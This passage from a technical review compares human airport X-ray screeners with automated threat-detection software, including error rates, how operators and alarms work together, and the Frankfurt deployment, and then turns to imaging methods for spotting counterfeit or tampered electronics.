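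Unrealistic images probably explain part of the gap, because a screener who notices that an image looks artificial can press the button without recognising a weapon. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 TIP images from their own airport. In 34% of the images, the screeners saw either a visible flaw, such as an item that seemed to pass through a solid object, or a scene that no real attacker would create. They saw such faults in 65% of the images of trays of loose belongings, compared with 8% of the images of bags.

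TIP also usually provides no false-alarm rate, which a comparison needs as well as a detection rate. The system at the airport in Buser and colleagues' study recorded only the total number of other bags that screeners rejected. Many of those bags broke the rules on liquids or electronics, so the total is a poor measure of how often screeners mistook a harmless object for a threat.

Laboratory tests fill this gap, since the experimenter knows which scans are harmless. The X-Ray Competency Assessment Test, a typical example, has 256 images of passenger bags, half of them with a threat. Each threat appears once in its most recognisable view and once in an unusual one, and screeners have 15 seconds to decide. The experiment by Sterchi and colleagues described earlier used a similar design with 128 images. Unlike TIP, these tests control the items and the false-alarm rate, but screeners expect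 to find a threat when half the bags hold one.

### Does the 80 to 90% figure hold?

Computer-vision papers often justify automation by stating that screeners, with a few seconds per bag at busy times, detect only about 80 to 90% of threats. The figure probably goes back to a 2007 conference paper by Michel, de Ruiter and colleagues, *Computer-Based Training Increases Efficiency in X-Ray Image Interpretation by Aviation Security Screeners*. If so, the citation is wrong, because the paper gives no hit rate. The team tested 97 screeners with the X-Ray Competency Assessment Test before, during and after about eight months of computer training, but withheld all performance values for security reasons and left the scale off its graphs.

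The paper reports that training improved detection substantially, mainly because screeners caught more threats, not because they raised fewer false alarms. The study had no untrained comparison group and everyone took the same test three times, so practice with the test may account for some of the gain.

The number itself is still a fair description of screeners' hit rates on familiar kinds of threat:

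| Test | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| TIP, earlier studies | about 80% to 90% | not measured |
| TIP, airport in the 2022 study of realism | 88% | not measured |
| Covert tests with real items | 79% | not measured |
| Laboratory, familiar items | 79% | 9% |
| Laboratory, items not met in training | 58% | 9% |

The last row is the exception, and it matters because an attacker can choose an item that is not in the training library. The evidence is also narrow, as most of it comes from one group of Swiss researchers and a few European airports.

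Calling the figure "accuracy" adds to the confusion. In the laboratory experiment, screeners had a hit rate of 79% on familiar items but judged 85% of bags correctly, counting only bags that held a familiar item or no threat. That share would rise to 91% if only one bag in a thousand held a threat.

### What makes screeners miss threats

A screener has to look at the right place and then recognise what is there. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews about fifteen years of research and covers both steps, because eye tracking can show whether a screener looked at an item they missed. Some conditions make either step harder, and others change how readily a screener raises an alarm.

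Akcay and Breckon report that screeners take longer to judge cluttered bags and detect fewer threats in them, and that they find significantly fewer threats when passengers leave laptops in their bags. Several countries now let passengers do this where the scanner has software that highlights possible explosives. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, note that the change speeds up the queue but makes the screeners' task harder.

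The viewing angle had an even clearer effect in the study by Michel and colleagues. The same threats were much harder to detect in an unusual view than in their usual one, although the gap narrowed with training. Difficulty also affected detection in the covert tests. The odds of finding the item in the tests that the airport's own staff rated most difficult were about an eighth of those in the easiest tests. That estimate may overstate the difference, because staff reviewed the difficulty ratings after they knew the results, and an item that someone has just missed may look harder than it was.

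Models also do worse on some of the scans that are hard for human operators. YOLOv8 scored 11 points lower on deliberately hidden items than on single ones, and the suppliers of commercial software repeatedly named overlap and awkward angles as causes of misses. Scanners with two views or CT help both operators and models.

People flag fewer bags when threats are rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect. Buser's doctoral thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (2023), describes an experiment in which 71 professional screeners inspected bags for an hour on two occasions. Half the bags held a threat on one occasion, and one in eight did on the other. When threats were rarer, the screeners decided faster and had lower hit and false-alarm rates. The experimenters had told them how common threats would be, but the screeners'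 false-alarm rate still shifted between the first and second 20 minutes. They seem to have adapted more to what they experienced than to what they had been told.

On the ordinary sensitivity measure d′, the screeners appeared to become better at detecting threats when threats were rarer. Buser considers that implausible. More likely, their ability stayed the same while their threshold moved, which the alternative measure dₐ allows for. The slope s estimated from this experiment was 0.65, close to the values in Sterchi and colleagues' work.

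Suppose screeners with a hit rate of 79% and a false-alarm rate of 9% become more reluctant to stop bags, and their false-alarm rate falls to 3%. With dₐ constant and s set to 0.6, their hit rate would fall to about 69%, even though their eyesight and knowledge had not changed. Laboratory tests in which half the bags hold a threat are therefore likely to give higher hit rates than the same people would achieve at a checkpoint, other things being equal. TIP partly offsets the effect by showing screeners a threat in every few dozen bags.

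Software with a fixed threshold does not drift in this way, but software that kept learning from its results at the checkpoint could. Because almost every bag is harmless, it might learn never to raise an alarm. CASRA's *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023) gives this as one reason why suppliers do not let their products adapt while in use. Instead, suppliers use feedback from airports to improve their products and release updates, which may need new certification.

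The evidence that fatigue impairs detection is weaker than one might expect, though fatigue is the most common reason given for expecting software to outperform screeners. European rules limit continuous inspection to 20 minutes, after which screeners rest or move to another task. In the thesis experiment, screeners' detection held steady for a full hour. Ten-minute breaks did not affect detection, although screeners who worked without breaks reported more distress.

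Buser then tested longer sessions at a working airport. For four months, 22 screeners could inspect images for up to an hour at a time in a quiet room away from the lanes. They judged about 250,000 bags, more than 6,000 of them with an inserted threat. Their hit rate fell over the session only when they processed many bags per minute. An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, which the thesis summarises, found a similar pattern. When screeners judged more than 5.4 bags a minute, their hit rate fell by two percentage points over sessions of up to 30 minutes.

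The new field study probably understates the effect of fatigue, because screeners could stop whenever they felt tired and their sessions averaged 35 minutes. Still, differences between individual screeners explained about 10% of the variation in whether they spotted an inserted threat, while time spent screening, workload, date and hour of day together explained less than 2%. Who is screening appears to matter more than how long they have been working. Software that doesn't tire would therefore raise detection by a few percentage points at most, unless it is also better at recognising threats.

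### What the suppliers report

CASRA, the Center for Adaptive Security Research and Applications in Zurich, asked suppliers of automated prohibited items detection systems (APIDS) about their products in 2021 and 2023. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation paid for the project. The 2023 report covers ten companies, some of which make scanners while others sell software that connects to other companies' machines.

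Suppliers that gave figures reported hit rates above 80% for almost every category of item, and often above 90%. Their false-alarm rates ranged from almost zero to 10% and averaged below 5%. Most of the underlying answers are not public. Of the ten companies, only Nuctech and Rapiscan have hit rates in the published table. Nuctech gives 85% to 98%, with fewer than 5% false alarms. Rapiscan gives minimum rates of 80% to 90%, depending on the kind of item, with fewer than 10% false alarms. Smiths Detection also gives fewer than 10% false alarms, but describes its hit rate only as "high and at least comparable to human operators", without a number or a test to support it. The Rapiscan and Smiths entries date from the first survey because neither company updated its answers in 2023.

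CASRA cautions that the hit rates do not come from a fixed, comparable set of prohibited items and are only a rough estimate of what the systems can do. A supplier that tests with large metal weapons in lightly packed bags can report a higher rate than one that tests with items that are harder to detect, even if the second supplier's product is better.

The companies also ran the tests themselves. Some used thousands of images of real bags, and others mixed in synthetic images made by merging a threat with a scan of a harmless bag. CASRA warns that a model trained on merged images may learn to detect traces of the merging instead of the threat. If the test images contain the same traces, the measured hit rate will be too high. A screener can similarly recognise a TIP image because it looks artificial.

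The false-alarm rates are also ambiguous, because CASRA describes a false alarm as a mark on a harmless item but does not say whether the percentages are of items or of bags. Suppliers probably mean bags, since a rate of 5% per item would stop far too many bags. Laboratory false-alarm rates for human screeners always refer to whole bags.

### Why the figures cannot decide the matter

Nuctech's software seems to do much better than the screeners in the laboratory experiment when their figures are compared. The screeners caught 79% of familiar items at a false-alarm rate of 9%. At Nuctech's limit of 5%, the same dₐ calculation lowers their hit rate to about 73%, which is 12 points below the bottom of Nuctech's range.

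That conclusion would be unsafe even though the false-alarm rates now agree. The screeners judged rotated and partly covered items that researchers had chosen to be difficult, and nobody outside Nuctech knows which items the company used. Nuctech also sells machines with two views and CT, and does not say which machine produced the figures. A second view alone raised the scores of the prototype for US checkpoints. Some or all of the apparent 12-point lead could come from the scanner or the choice of items.

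A fair comparison would test models and screeners on the same scans and give the screeners the views and image tools they have at work. The threats should be new to both. Screeners do about 20 points worse on items outside their training, and models may do worse as well, so testing only one of them on familiar objects would bias the result. A dataset that repeats the same few objects, as the US prototype's did, favours the model over a screener who has never seen them.

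A fair comparison requires models and screeners to make the same decision, which at a checkpoint is whether to stop the bag. Mean average precision does not measure that decision, so comparing it with the 80 to 90% figure for screeners is meaningless, even when the numbers are similar.

Benchmark studies can contribute little to this question, as *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* shows. It cites monotony, stress and human error as reasons to automate screening, then ranks ten detectors against one another by mean average precision, speed and size. No screeners judged the same images, so the ranking cannot show that any of the detectors would outperform a screener.

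The false-alarm rates have to match too, and a single hit rate and false-alarm rate for the screeners and for the model are a poor basis for matching them. Sterchi and colleagues' second experiment offers a better method. They asked 124 screeners how confident they were in each decision, which gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate at every level of confidence and traces a full ROC curve. A model's scores produce the same kind of curve, so researchers could compare the two hit rates at whatever false-alarm rate an airport can accept, without assuming a value for s.

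The test also needs enough threats. The first experiment by Sterchi and colleagues used 64. If a model catches 80% of 64 threats, the margin of error from chance alone is about 10 percentage points either way. With 1,000 threats, it is about 2.5 points. Having many screeners judge the same 64 scans reduces the effect of individual differences but does not make the threats more representative. A result from a small set could reverse with a different selection of knives.

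Prevalence, the share of bags that hold a threat, is the hardest condition to reproduce. If half the test bags hold a threat, screeners raise alarms more readily than at work, while the software's behavior does not change. If only one bag in a thousand holds a threat, a laboratory would need a million bags to include 1,000 threats. Airports could get closer to realistic prevalence than laboratories, because they already use threat image projection (TIP) to insert known threats into ordinary traffic. In one version of TIP, the system shows a prepared image of a whole bag between real ones, and some of these images can show harmless bags. Buser and colleagues note that this would measure false alarms as well as hits, and that staff could remove unrealistic images beforehand.

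An airport could measure the hit and false-alarm rates of both screeners and detection software under working conditions by having them judge the same prepared images, with the software's marks hidden from the screener. The images would have to come from real scans of packed threats, so that neither the screener nor the software could succeed by recognising signs of merging. The test would still measure the software on its own, whereas most suppliers with systems in use told CASRA that a screener resolves the alarms on the screen or staff deal with them at a separate recheck station.

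## What happens when operators and models work together?

Operators and software together catch more threats than operators alone if every bag the software flags is searched. If operators can dismiss an alarm after looking at the image, they also dismiss many correct ones. In two experiments, operators who could dismiss alarms stopped fewer hard-to-recognise explosives than the software had marked. Most of the evidence comes from simulated alarms for explosives, because software that marks guns and knives is newer.

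### Three ways to divide the work

Airports handle alarms from explosives detection software in two ways. In on-screen alarm resolution, the software draws a red frame around a suspicious area and the screener decides whether the alarm is real. Only bags that the screener rejects go to a secondary search, where another officer swabs them for traces of explosives or opens them. With an automated decision, every bag with an alarm goes to the secondary search, but the screener still inspects each image for threats that the software has not marked. According to CASRA's newsletter *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), airports in most countries use the automated decision, but some countries prefer on-screen resolution because it reduces the number of searches.

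A third arrangement would let the software clear most bags and show operators only the images it flags. Airport body scanners already work much like this, since officers act on the software's marks and never see the image.

Three rates determine how many threats each arrangement stops. Let a be the share of threats that the software marks, c the share of marked threats that the operator confirms, and u the share of unmarked threats that the operator finds anyway. As an invented example, take software that marks 90% of threats and 5% of harmless bags, and an operator who flags 80% of threats and 9% of harmless bags whether or not there is a mark:

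| Arrangement | Share of threats stopped | Result in the example | Harmless bags stopped, per 1,000 | Images the operator views, per 1,000 harmless bags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | – | 80% | 90 | 1,000 |
| Operator sees the mark and decides | ac + (1 − a)u | 80% | 90 | 1,000 |
| Alarm sends the bag to a search | a + (1 − a)u | 98% | 136 | 1,000 |
| Operator sees only alarmed images | ac | 72% | about 5 | 50 |

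If the operator makes the decision, even excellent software helps only when its marks change that decision. Sending every alarm to a search raises the share of threats stopped to 98%, provided that the search finds the threat, but adds 46 needless searches per 1,000 harmless bags. Showing operators only the alarmed images removes 95% of the viewing work, but stops fewer threats than the operator would alone, because nobody looks at the bags the software has cleared. An operator with so few images could spend longer on each and might confirm more than 80% of the marked threats, but even a perfect operator could not stop more than the 90% that the software marks. None of the experiments below tested this arrangement.

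### How many alarms would a checkpoint get?

TSA screened 2.1 billion carry-on bags in 2025, according to its acting head's statement to Congress (McNeill, 2026, *Testimony of Ha McNeill*). If software raised a false alarm on 5% of them, there would be 105 million false alarms a year, or about 288,000 a day.

Firearms are far rarer. TSA (2025) counted 6,678 at its checkpoints in 2024, about 94% of them loaded. TSA also screened 2.1 billion carry-on bags that year, so officers found one firearm in roughly every 314,000 bags. The table compares the two numbers at several false-alarm rates:

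| False-alarm rate | False alarms per year | False alarms per firearm found |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 420 million | 62,900 |
| 5% | 105 million | 15,700 |
| 1% | 21 million | 3,100 |
| 0.1% | 2.1 million | 310 |

The count includes only the firearms that officers found. If they had missed an equal number, a 5% false-alarm rate would still mean about 7,900 false alarms for each firearm that passengers carried. Officers would also see correct alarms for knives, tools and other banned items.

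The labour for this many searches could be manageable. If each secondary search took three minutes, 105 million searches would take 5.25 million hours, the yearly work of about 2,600 full-time officers. TSA has about 61,000 essential staff. CASRA also cites computer simulations in which a checkpoint could send about 5% of bags to a secondary search without more staff, but it regards 20% as impractical.

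Better scanners should help. In 2021, airports and manufacturers expected explosives detection based on CT to bring the false alarm rate below 5%. However, according to *TSA Modernization* (Sununu, 2026), testimony by the head of the trade association Airlines for America, TSA expects to finish installing CT at American checkpoints in fiscal year 2049 at current funding, or by 2029 with enough money.

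The harder problem is what so many false alarms do to the judgement of the people who resolve them. The share of alarms that are correct depends on prevalence:

share correct = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

CASRA estimates that 1% to 2% of the images a screener sees contain explosives, almost all of them simulated, because airports insert test images and run covert tests. If 1.5% of images contain explosives, software with a hit rate of 86% and a false-alarm rate of 20% would be right in 6% of its alarms. Software with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would be right in 15%. Without the tests, nearly every alarm would be false.

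### Why screeners dismiss correct alarms

People who hear many false alarms begin to ignore the true ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, measured how much this matters at a checkpoint. Their two experiments, with screeners from two international airports, compared screening without software, with screeners resolving the software's alarms on screen, and with the software deciding automatically. The automated decision gave the best detection but slightly raised the false-alarm rate, to a level the researchers considered acceptable for an airport.

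The software in those experiments used a single view of each bag. CASRA then tested whether machines with two views, or with fewer false alarms, would lead screeners to trust the marks more. The newsletter, in which David Huegli summarises the study, describes a simulated task where screeners looked for guns, knives and explosives. The software marked only possible explosives, and the screeners could accept or dismiss each alarm. The researchers compared three versions of the software:

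| Version | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that were correct | Share of alarms that screeners followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the machines in use | 86% | 20% | about 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | about 50% | 48% |
| Switched on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | about 30% | 32% |

The last two columns would be identical if screeners followed every correct alarm and no false one. They nearly match, but screeners can also reach the right total by following the wrong alarms. With the first version of the software, screeners dismissed about half of the correct alarms on the explosives that were hardest to recognise, and together with the software they found fewer of these explosives than the software had marked. Screeners did much better with complete simulated bombs, finding 79% to 88% of them, well above the hit rate of the two weaker versions of the software.

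Screeners followed correct alarms more often than false ones, and they cleared most of the false alarms. They sent about the same share of harmless bags to a search whether the software's own false-alarm rate was 20% or 5%, and only slightly more than without software. On-screen resolution therefore limits unnecessary searches, as airports want, but screeners also clear some real threats.

CASRA recommends that screeners send every bag that triggers an alarm to a search if fewer than half of the alarms are correct. That would apply at almost every checkpoint, because at a prevalence of 1.5%, software with a hit rate of 86% would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.3% for half its alarms to be correct. The published rates imply that about 9% of the test images in the experiment contained explosives, so screeners saw far more correct alarms than they would at work.

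Harder images make the cry-wolf effect worse. In a 2022 study of task difficulty, Huegli and colleagues analysed results from 98 of the 100 professional screeners they tested. One group judged images of electronics in separate trays without software, a second judged the same kind of image with software, and a third used the software on bags with the electronics left inside. Each screener judged 384 images, 16 of which contained simulated explosives. The software flagged 12 of those 16 and falsely flagged about 9% of the others.

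Screeners dismissed 42% of the correct alarms on trays and 54% of those on packed bags. They found more explosives with the software than without it when the electronics were in trays, but the advantage disappeared when they were in bags. The published rates also allow a calculation of what would have happened if every alarm had led to a search:

| | Trays: explosives stopped | Trays: harmless images stopped | Packed bags: explosives stopped | Packed bags: harmless images stopped |
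|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 75% | 9% | 75% | 9% |
| Screeners could dismiss alarms | 54% | 9% | 39% | 3% |
| Every alarm leads to a search | 85% | 17% | 80% | 12% |

For packed bags, automatic searches would roughly double the hit rate and quadruple the false-alarm rate. This calculation assumes that screeners would treat unmarked images the same way under both arrangements. They might inspect them less carefully if they knew they had no say over the software's alarms, or more carefully because they would no longer spend time judging alarms.

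### Threats that both miss

An automatic search cannot help with a threat that the software fails to mark. Suppose that the model misses 10% of threats and the operator misses 20%. Of 1,000 threats, the model misses 100. How many of those 100 also get past the operator depends on whether the two fail on the same bags:

| Share of the model's misses that the operator also misses | Threats both miss, per 1,000 | Joint miss rate |
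|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent errors) | 20 | 2% |
| 50% | 50 | 5% |
| 100% (errors coincide) | 100 | 10% |

A model that misses 10% of threats and an operator who misses 20% will both miss the same threat 2% of the time (0.10 × 0.20) if their errors are independent. If the operator misses every threat that the model misses, the joint miss rate is 10%, no better than the model alone. An airport that knows only the two individual miss rates could therefore be wrong about its joint miss rate by a factor of five.

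Operators and models can make the same errors because some images, such as those with heavily overlapping objects or awkward viewing angles, are hard for both. An operator may also miss a threat because the software didn't mark it. When software rarely misses a threat, people learn that an unmarked image is almost always harmless and search it less thoroughly. Psychologists call the resulting mistakes omission errors.

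In the 2022 experiment, screeners missed 60% of the unmarked explosives in trays and 82% of those in packed bags. Because the software left a quarter of the explosives unmarked, both the software and the screeners missed 15% of all explosives in trays and about 20% in packed bags. Screeners also passed more of the unmarked harmless images for packed bags (97%) than for trays (91%).

These rates come from only four unmarked images per screener, so they depend heavily on which four were chosen. The researchers' X-ray experts also placed the marks by hand instead of using the output of a real detector. The experiment therefore shows how people behave when a mark is missing, but not how often real software and real screeners fail on the same bag. It also does not separate the effect of the missing mark from the difficulty of the images, since some screeners would have missed these explosives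 when working without software.

Screeners are much better at finding threats the software hasn't marked when those threats are easy to recognise. In a 2025 experiment, described below, the simulated bombs had parts that trained screeners know well. The software again marked 75% of them, but screeners and software together found 90% to 93%.

To measure the joint miss rate for real software, an airport would need to know, for each threat, whether the screener found it and whether the software did. The test described in the previous section, in which screeners and software judge the same images separately, would provide those results, and the airport would only have to count the threats that neither found. Repeating the test with the software's marks visible to screeners would show how many more threats they miss because the software did not mark them.

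### Marks in the wrong place

Software can also mark a harmless object in a bag that contains a threat elsewhere, an error researchers call a miscue. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested how miscues affect professional screeners. They analysed results from 99 of the 112 participants, excluding seven with unusually low detection rates and six who had not finished.

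The screeners judged 534 images of cabin bags, with 15 seconds for each. The set contained 64 bombs, 32 guns and 32 knives, all added by computer to scans of real bags. As before, the software was meant to mark only explosives. It marked 48 of the 64 bombs in every group and also made 32 mistakes, which the researchers distributed differently among three groups:

| Group | Wrong marks on harmless bags | Wrong marks on bags with a gun | Wrong marks on bags with a knife |
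|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Miscues only | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Both | 16 | 8 | 8 |

Screeners in the two groups with miscues found fewer knives than those in the group without them. The difference was about 8 percentage points, which Huegli and colleagues consider small in statistical terms but substantial for security. The difference was smaller for guns, which are easier to detect. Neither bomb detection nor the false-alarm rate differed significantly between the groups.

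The effect on a bag with a wrong mark may be larger than 8 points, because only half of the knife images in the miscue-only group had one. If the whole loss came from those images, screeners' miss rate on them rose by about 16 points. The group with both kinds of mistake did about as badly, although only a quarter of its knife images had a wrong mark. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners in the miscue group learned that a wrong alarm always meant a threat elsewhere in the bag. Screeners at a real checkpoint could not use that clue, because most wrong alarms there are on harmless bags.

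It is less clear why screeners missed the knives. The researchers suggest that a wrong mark may make people stop searching too early, as radiologists sometimes do after finding one abnormality. But the groups took equally long to respond to images with a threat. Screeners may have spent the time on the mark instead of the rest of the bag, or looked at the knife without recognising it. Only eye tracking could distinguish between these explanations. CASRA has run an eye-tracking experiment with software that marks guns and knives, to measure how long screeners look at threats with and without the marks. Its announcement includes no findings, which CASRA says will follow once the analysis is complete.

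The laboratory rules may have exaggerated the loss, because an image counted as a hit only if the screener clicked on the real threat. At an airport, a screener who rejected the bag because of a mark on the wrong object would still send it to a search, and the officer might find the knife. This is another reason to search every alarmed bag, as Huegli and colleagues recommend. They also want screeners to keep checking the whole image for guns, knives and bombs. A search would help less if the officer checked only the marked object.

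Wrong marks may mislead screeners more at work than they did in the laboratory. A quarter of the test images contained a threat, and the researchers expect wrong marks to mislead people more when threats are rare. The screeners had also been told in the instructions that marks could be wrong.

### Experience and trust

Software helps inexperienced screeners most. In the 2018 experiments by Hättenschwiler and colleagues, experienced screeners were already good at finding complete bombs, and alarms improved only their detection of explosives that were harder to spot. Screeners with less than a year in the job got substantially better at detecting both.

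*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) reports a smaller experiment that found a similar pattern with guns and knives. It compared 30 certified screeners with 31 students, one of whom was later excluded. Half of each group could switch on software that either warned of a threat somewhere in the image or put a frame around it. The software gave false alarms or miscues on a quarter of the images, but it always raised an alarm when there was a threat.

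Sensitivity, d′, rose from 1.15 to 1.49 among the students who had the software. Among the screeners it was 2.29 without software and 2.33 with it, which is no real difference. But the software did change how readily both groups flagged a bag, which the researchers measured with

c = −½ · [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A lower c means a lower threshold for raising the alarm. Screeners' average c was 0.43 without software and 0.17 with it. Combined with the d′ values, these averages imply that screeners with software caught about 84% of threats instead of 76%, but flagged 9% of harmless bags instead of 6%. The students' hit rate rose from about 48% to 67%, and their false-alarm rate from 11% to 15%. By the paper's own formula, a lower c means more alarms, although its discussion describes the change as fewer alarms. For the screeners, an instruction to be more cautious might have had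 the same effect as the software.

The screeners followed 76% of the software's alarms and the students 58%. Both groups gave the software similar trust ratings, but higher ratings were associated with following more alarms only among the students. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that experts use software to confirm a decision they have already made, while novices use it to make the decision. If so, an airport can learn little about how screeners will use a new system by asking whether they trust it.

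The experiment was easy for the experts and used grey images, whereas screeners normally work in colour. Only 12 screeners provided data on following alarms, because three others never switched the software on. The experiment also could not reveal over-reliance, because every image that contained a threat had an alarm.

Software can make novices worse at screening, too. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) tested 45 people with no screening experience, who had either 5 or 10 seconds for each image. Participants uncovered each bag bit by bit with a mouse, which let the researchers record how much of it they had searched. In half of the test, a red or green signal showed whether the software had found a threat, but not where. The signal was right 85% of the time, with eight false alarms and one missed threat in each block of 60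 images.

Performance was worse with the signal than without it. Rieger and colleagues conclude that even a fairly accurate aid may not help if it is no better than the person using it. The red signal also applied to the whole bag, so viewers still had to search all of it, whereas a frame would have shown them which object to check. This may help explain why these novices did not benefit while Chavaillaz and colleagues' students did.

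### The rollout at Frankfurt

Frankfurt Airport now uses APIDS, the software that marks guns, knives and other banned items, in daily operation. Fraport introduced it in early 2026 on more than 50 Smiths Detection CT scanners in all the airport's terminals. Fraport's *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security* describes this as a first in Europe. The rollout followed several months of joint testing with the German Federal Police, who certified the system. The European Union had approved the test phase.

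Security staff make the final decision about what to do with items the software marks. Fraport expects the system to make checks more precise and more efficient, but gives no hit rate, false-alarm rate or comparison of screeners with and without the software.

"Final decision" could describe two of the arrangements above. Staff might look at the mark and clear the bag on the screen, or they might have to search every marked bag and then decide what to do with the item. That choice made a large difference to detection in the experiments with explosives alarms. At 200 bags an hour and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the upper limit that Smiths Detection gives for its software, a screener would get a false alarm every three minutes and a real gun perhaps once in years. The cry-wolf effect is likely to be strongest in these conditions.

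Screeners may handle alarms for guns and knives better than alarms for explosives, however. They can usually recognise a knife inside a frame, but an unidentified mass is harder to judge. The 2022 experiment supports this, as screeners dismissed fewer correct alarms when the images were easier. CT images should also make it easier to judge whether an alarm is real. Fraport could test this by recording how often staff clear a marked test item on the screen and how many unmarked test items they find.

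## Can learned models find tampered electronics?

Inspecting electronics differs from screening a bag for an object that does not belong there, because a circuit board is full of small parts and the inspector has to work out whether one of them is fake, extra or altered. Learned models have done this fairly well on photographs of boards. X-ray and terahertz scans show more of the inside, but most published work on them measures image quality, and there is little evidence of how many tampered parts a model would catch.

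### What inspectors look for

Most counterfeiters want to sell a bad or unauthorised part as a good one. *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* (2014), a tutorial on detecting such chips, lists recycled, remarked, overproduced, cloned and defective chips, along with parts sold with forged documents. Recycled chips come from discarded equipment and remarked chips have false labels, and both may have visible signs of this on their housing. An overproduced chip is much harder to identify because the authorised factory made it from the real design, but in greater numbers than the contract allowed. An image of a chip also can't reveal that its documents are forged.

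Counterfeits have reached military supply chains. *The Big Hack Explained* (Mehta, Lu and colleagues, 2020), a review of ways to inspect circuit boards, reports that in 2010 a court convicted a man of buying cloned Cisco network parts meant for US Marine Corps networks in Iraq.

Other tampering is meant to spy or sabotage. A malicious change to a circuit, called a hardware Trojan, may be an added component, a substituted one or an altered connection, on the board or inside a chip. The best-known allegation came from Bloomberg Businessweek, which reported in October 2018 that Chinese subcontractors had put tiny spy chips on server boards sold by the US company Supermicro, and that Amazon and Apple had found some. All three companies denied it. Mehta and colleagues retell the story largely as fact, but their assessment of inspection methods holds even if the story is false. An inspector who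 knows what a board should contain can use a camera to find an extra component on its surface and X-rays to search its inner layers.

### Comparing a part with a golden reference

Inspectors usually compare a part with a golden reference, a trusted sample or design. It can be an image of a genuine board, a circuit diagram, a chip layout or a list of components. Botero, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware Trust and Assurance through Reverse Engineering*, count a physical chip as golden only if a trusted factory made it from a trusted layout, or if someone has fully checked its structure and behaviour.

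The inspector first makes an image of the part under the same conditions as the reference, and software then aligns the two. Alignment matters a great deal, as a row of five pixels shows:

| Row | Grey values | Difference from reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 200, 200, 80, 80, 200 | – |
| Genuine board, one pixel out of line | 200, 200, 200, 80, 80 | 0, 0, 120, 0, −120 |
| Altered board, well aligned | 200, 200, 80, 80, 120 | 0, 0, 0, 0, −80 |

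The genuine board differs more from the reference than the altered one does, so a threshold of 100 would flag the wrong board.

Next, the software segments the image, separating components and traces from the background. It can then compare the two images pixel by pixel, or identify each component and check the results against the bill of materials, the manufacturer's list of every part and its position. If the list has nine chips and the model finds ten, the board needs a closer look. The bill of materials does not cover traces, so checking them requires the full design file.

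Finally, the software flags suspicious differences. A learned model is most useful at this step because it can learn to distinguish them from harmless ones, such as a scratch or a slightly crooked component.

### What the scanners can resolve

The methods differ widely in the detail they show and in what they do to the part:

| Method | What it shows | Finest detail | Effect on the part |
|---|---|---|---|
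| Optical microscope or camera | Surface of a board, labels | Micrometres | None |
| Terahertz scan | Plastic housing and layers inside it | Tenths of a millimetre | None |
| X-ray CT of a board | Inner layers and hidden connections | Tens of micrometres for a whole board | None |
| Commercial X-ray CT for small samples | Larger structures in a chip | 300 to 1,000 nanometres | None, if the sample fits |
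| Experimental laboratory X-ray tool | Wiring in an older type of chip | 75 to 80 nanometres | Chip thinned first |
| X-rays from a synchrotron | Fine wiring in a chip | 4 nanometres | Chip usually thinned or cut |
| Electron microscope, layer by layer | Nearly the whole structure of a chip | A few nanometres | Destroyed |

X-ray CT suits boards well because it reveals the layers without taking the board apart. Mehta and colleagues report that a scan takes hours, compared with minutes for terahertz imaging and seconds for a camera. A CT image has only one colour channel, cannot identify components by itself, and has artefacts where dense and light materials meet. A variant called laminography works better on flat objects such as boards.

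Chips are harder because their wires are so small. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, describe a laboratory tool at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that comes close to what older chips require. An electron beam strikes a platinum layer on the back of the chip and produces X-rays from a spot less than 100 nanometres wide. The rays spread out as they pass through the circuit, so the image on the detector is enlarged by

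magnification = (distance from source to detector) / (distance from source to circuit)

The detector is 256 mm from the source and the circuit is about 0.01 mm from it, which gives a magnification of 25,000. To bring the source that close, the team had to thin the chip to six circuit layers and less than a hundredth of a millimetre of silicon. If the source were 1 mm from the circuit, the magnification would be 256, and each detector pixel would cover about 300 nanometres of the chip, too much to separate wires 160 nanometres wide. Researchers often call the method non-destructive because X-rays leave a chip intact, but this chip could not be used again after thinning.

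A new detector cut the scanning time from about 240 hours to just over 10, and image analysis suggests that two hours might have been enough. The tool turned the chip through only 45 degrees, so the images are coarser in depth than sideways by a factor of 1/sin(θ/2), where θ is the range of angles that the rays cover. Here θ was 78.5 degrees, including the spread of the beam, which gives a factor of 1.6.

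The scanned area measured roughly 25 by 10 micrometres. A chip one centimetre square contains about 400,000 such areas, so scanning them all at two hours each would take about 91 years. Inspectors would have to choose a small region or use many machines.

Synchrotrons, large particle accelerators that produce very intense X-rays, allow faster and more detailed scans, but a chip maker cannot keep one on site. In *BeST* (2026), researchers used the PETRA III synchrotron in Hamburg to scan part of a commercial microcontroller made with 40-nanometre technology. They thinned this chip from the back as well.

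### Terahertz scans of chip packages

Terahertz waves cannot show the circuit inside a chip, because the wires are thousands of times smaller than the wavelength. But a counterfeit chip may have a housing made of a slightly different plastic, which the echoes from the top and bottom of a layer can reveal. The refractive index, which says how much the material slows the waves, is then

n = c·Δt / (2d)

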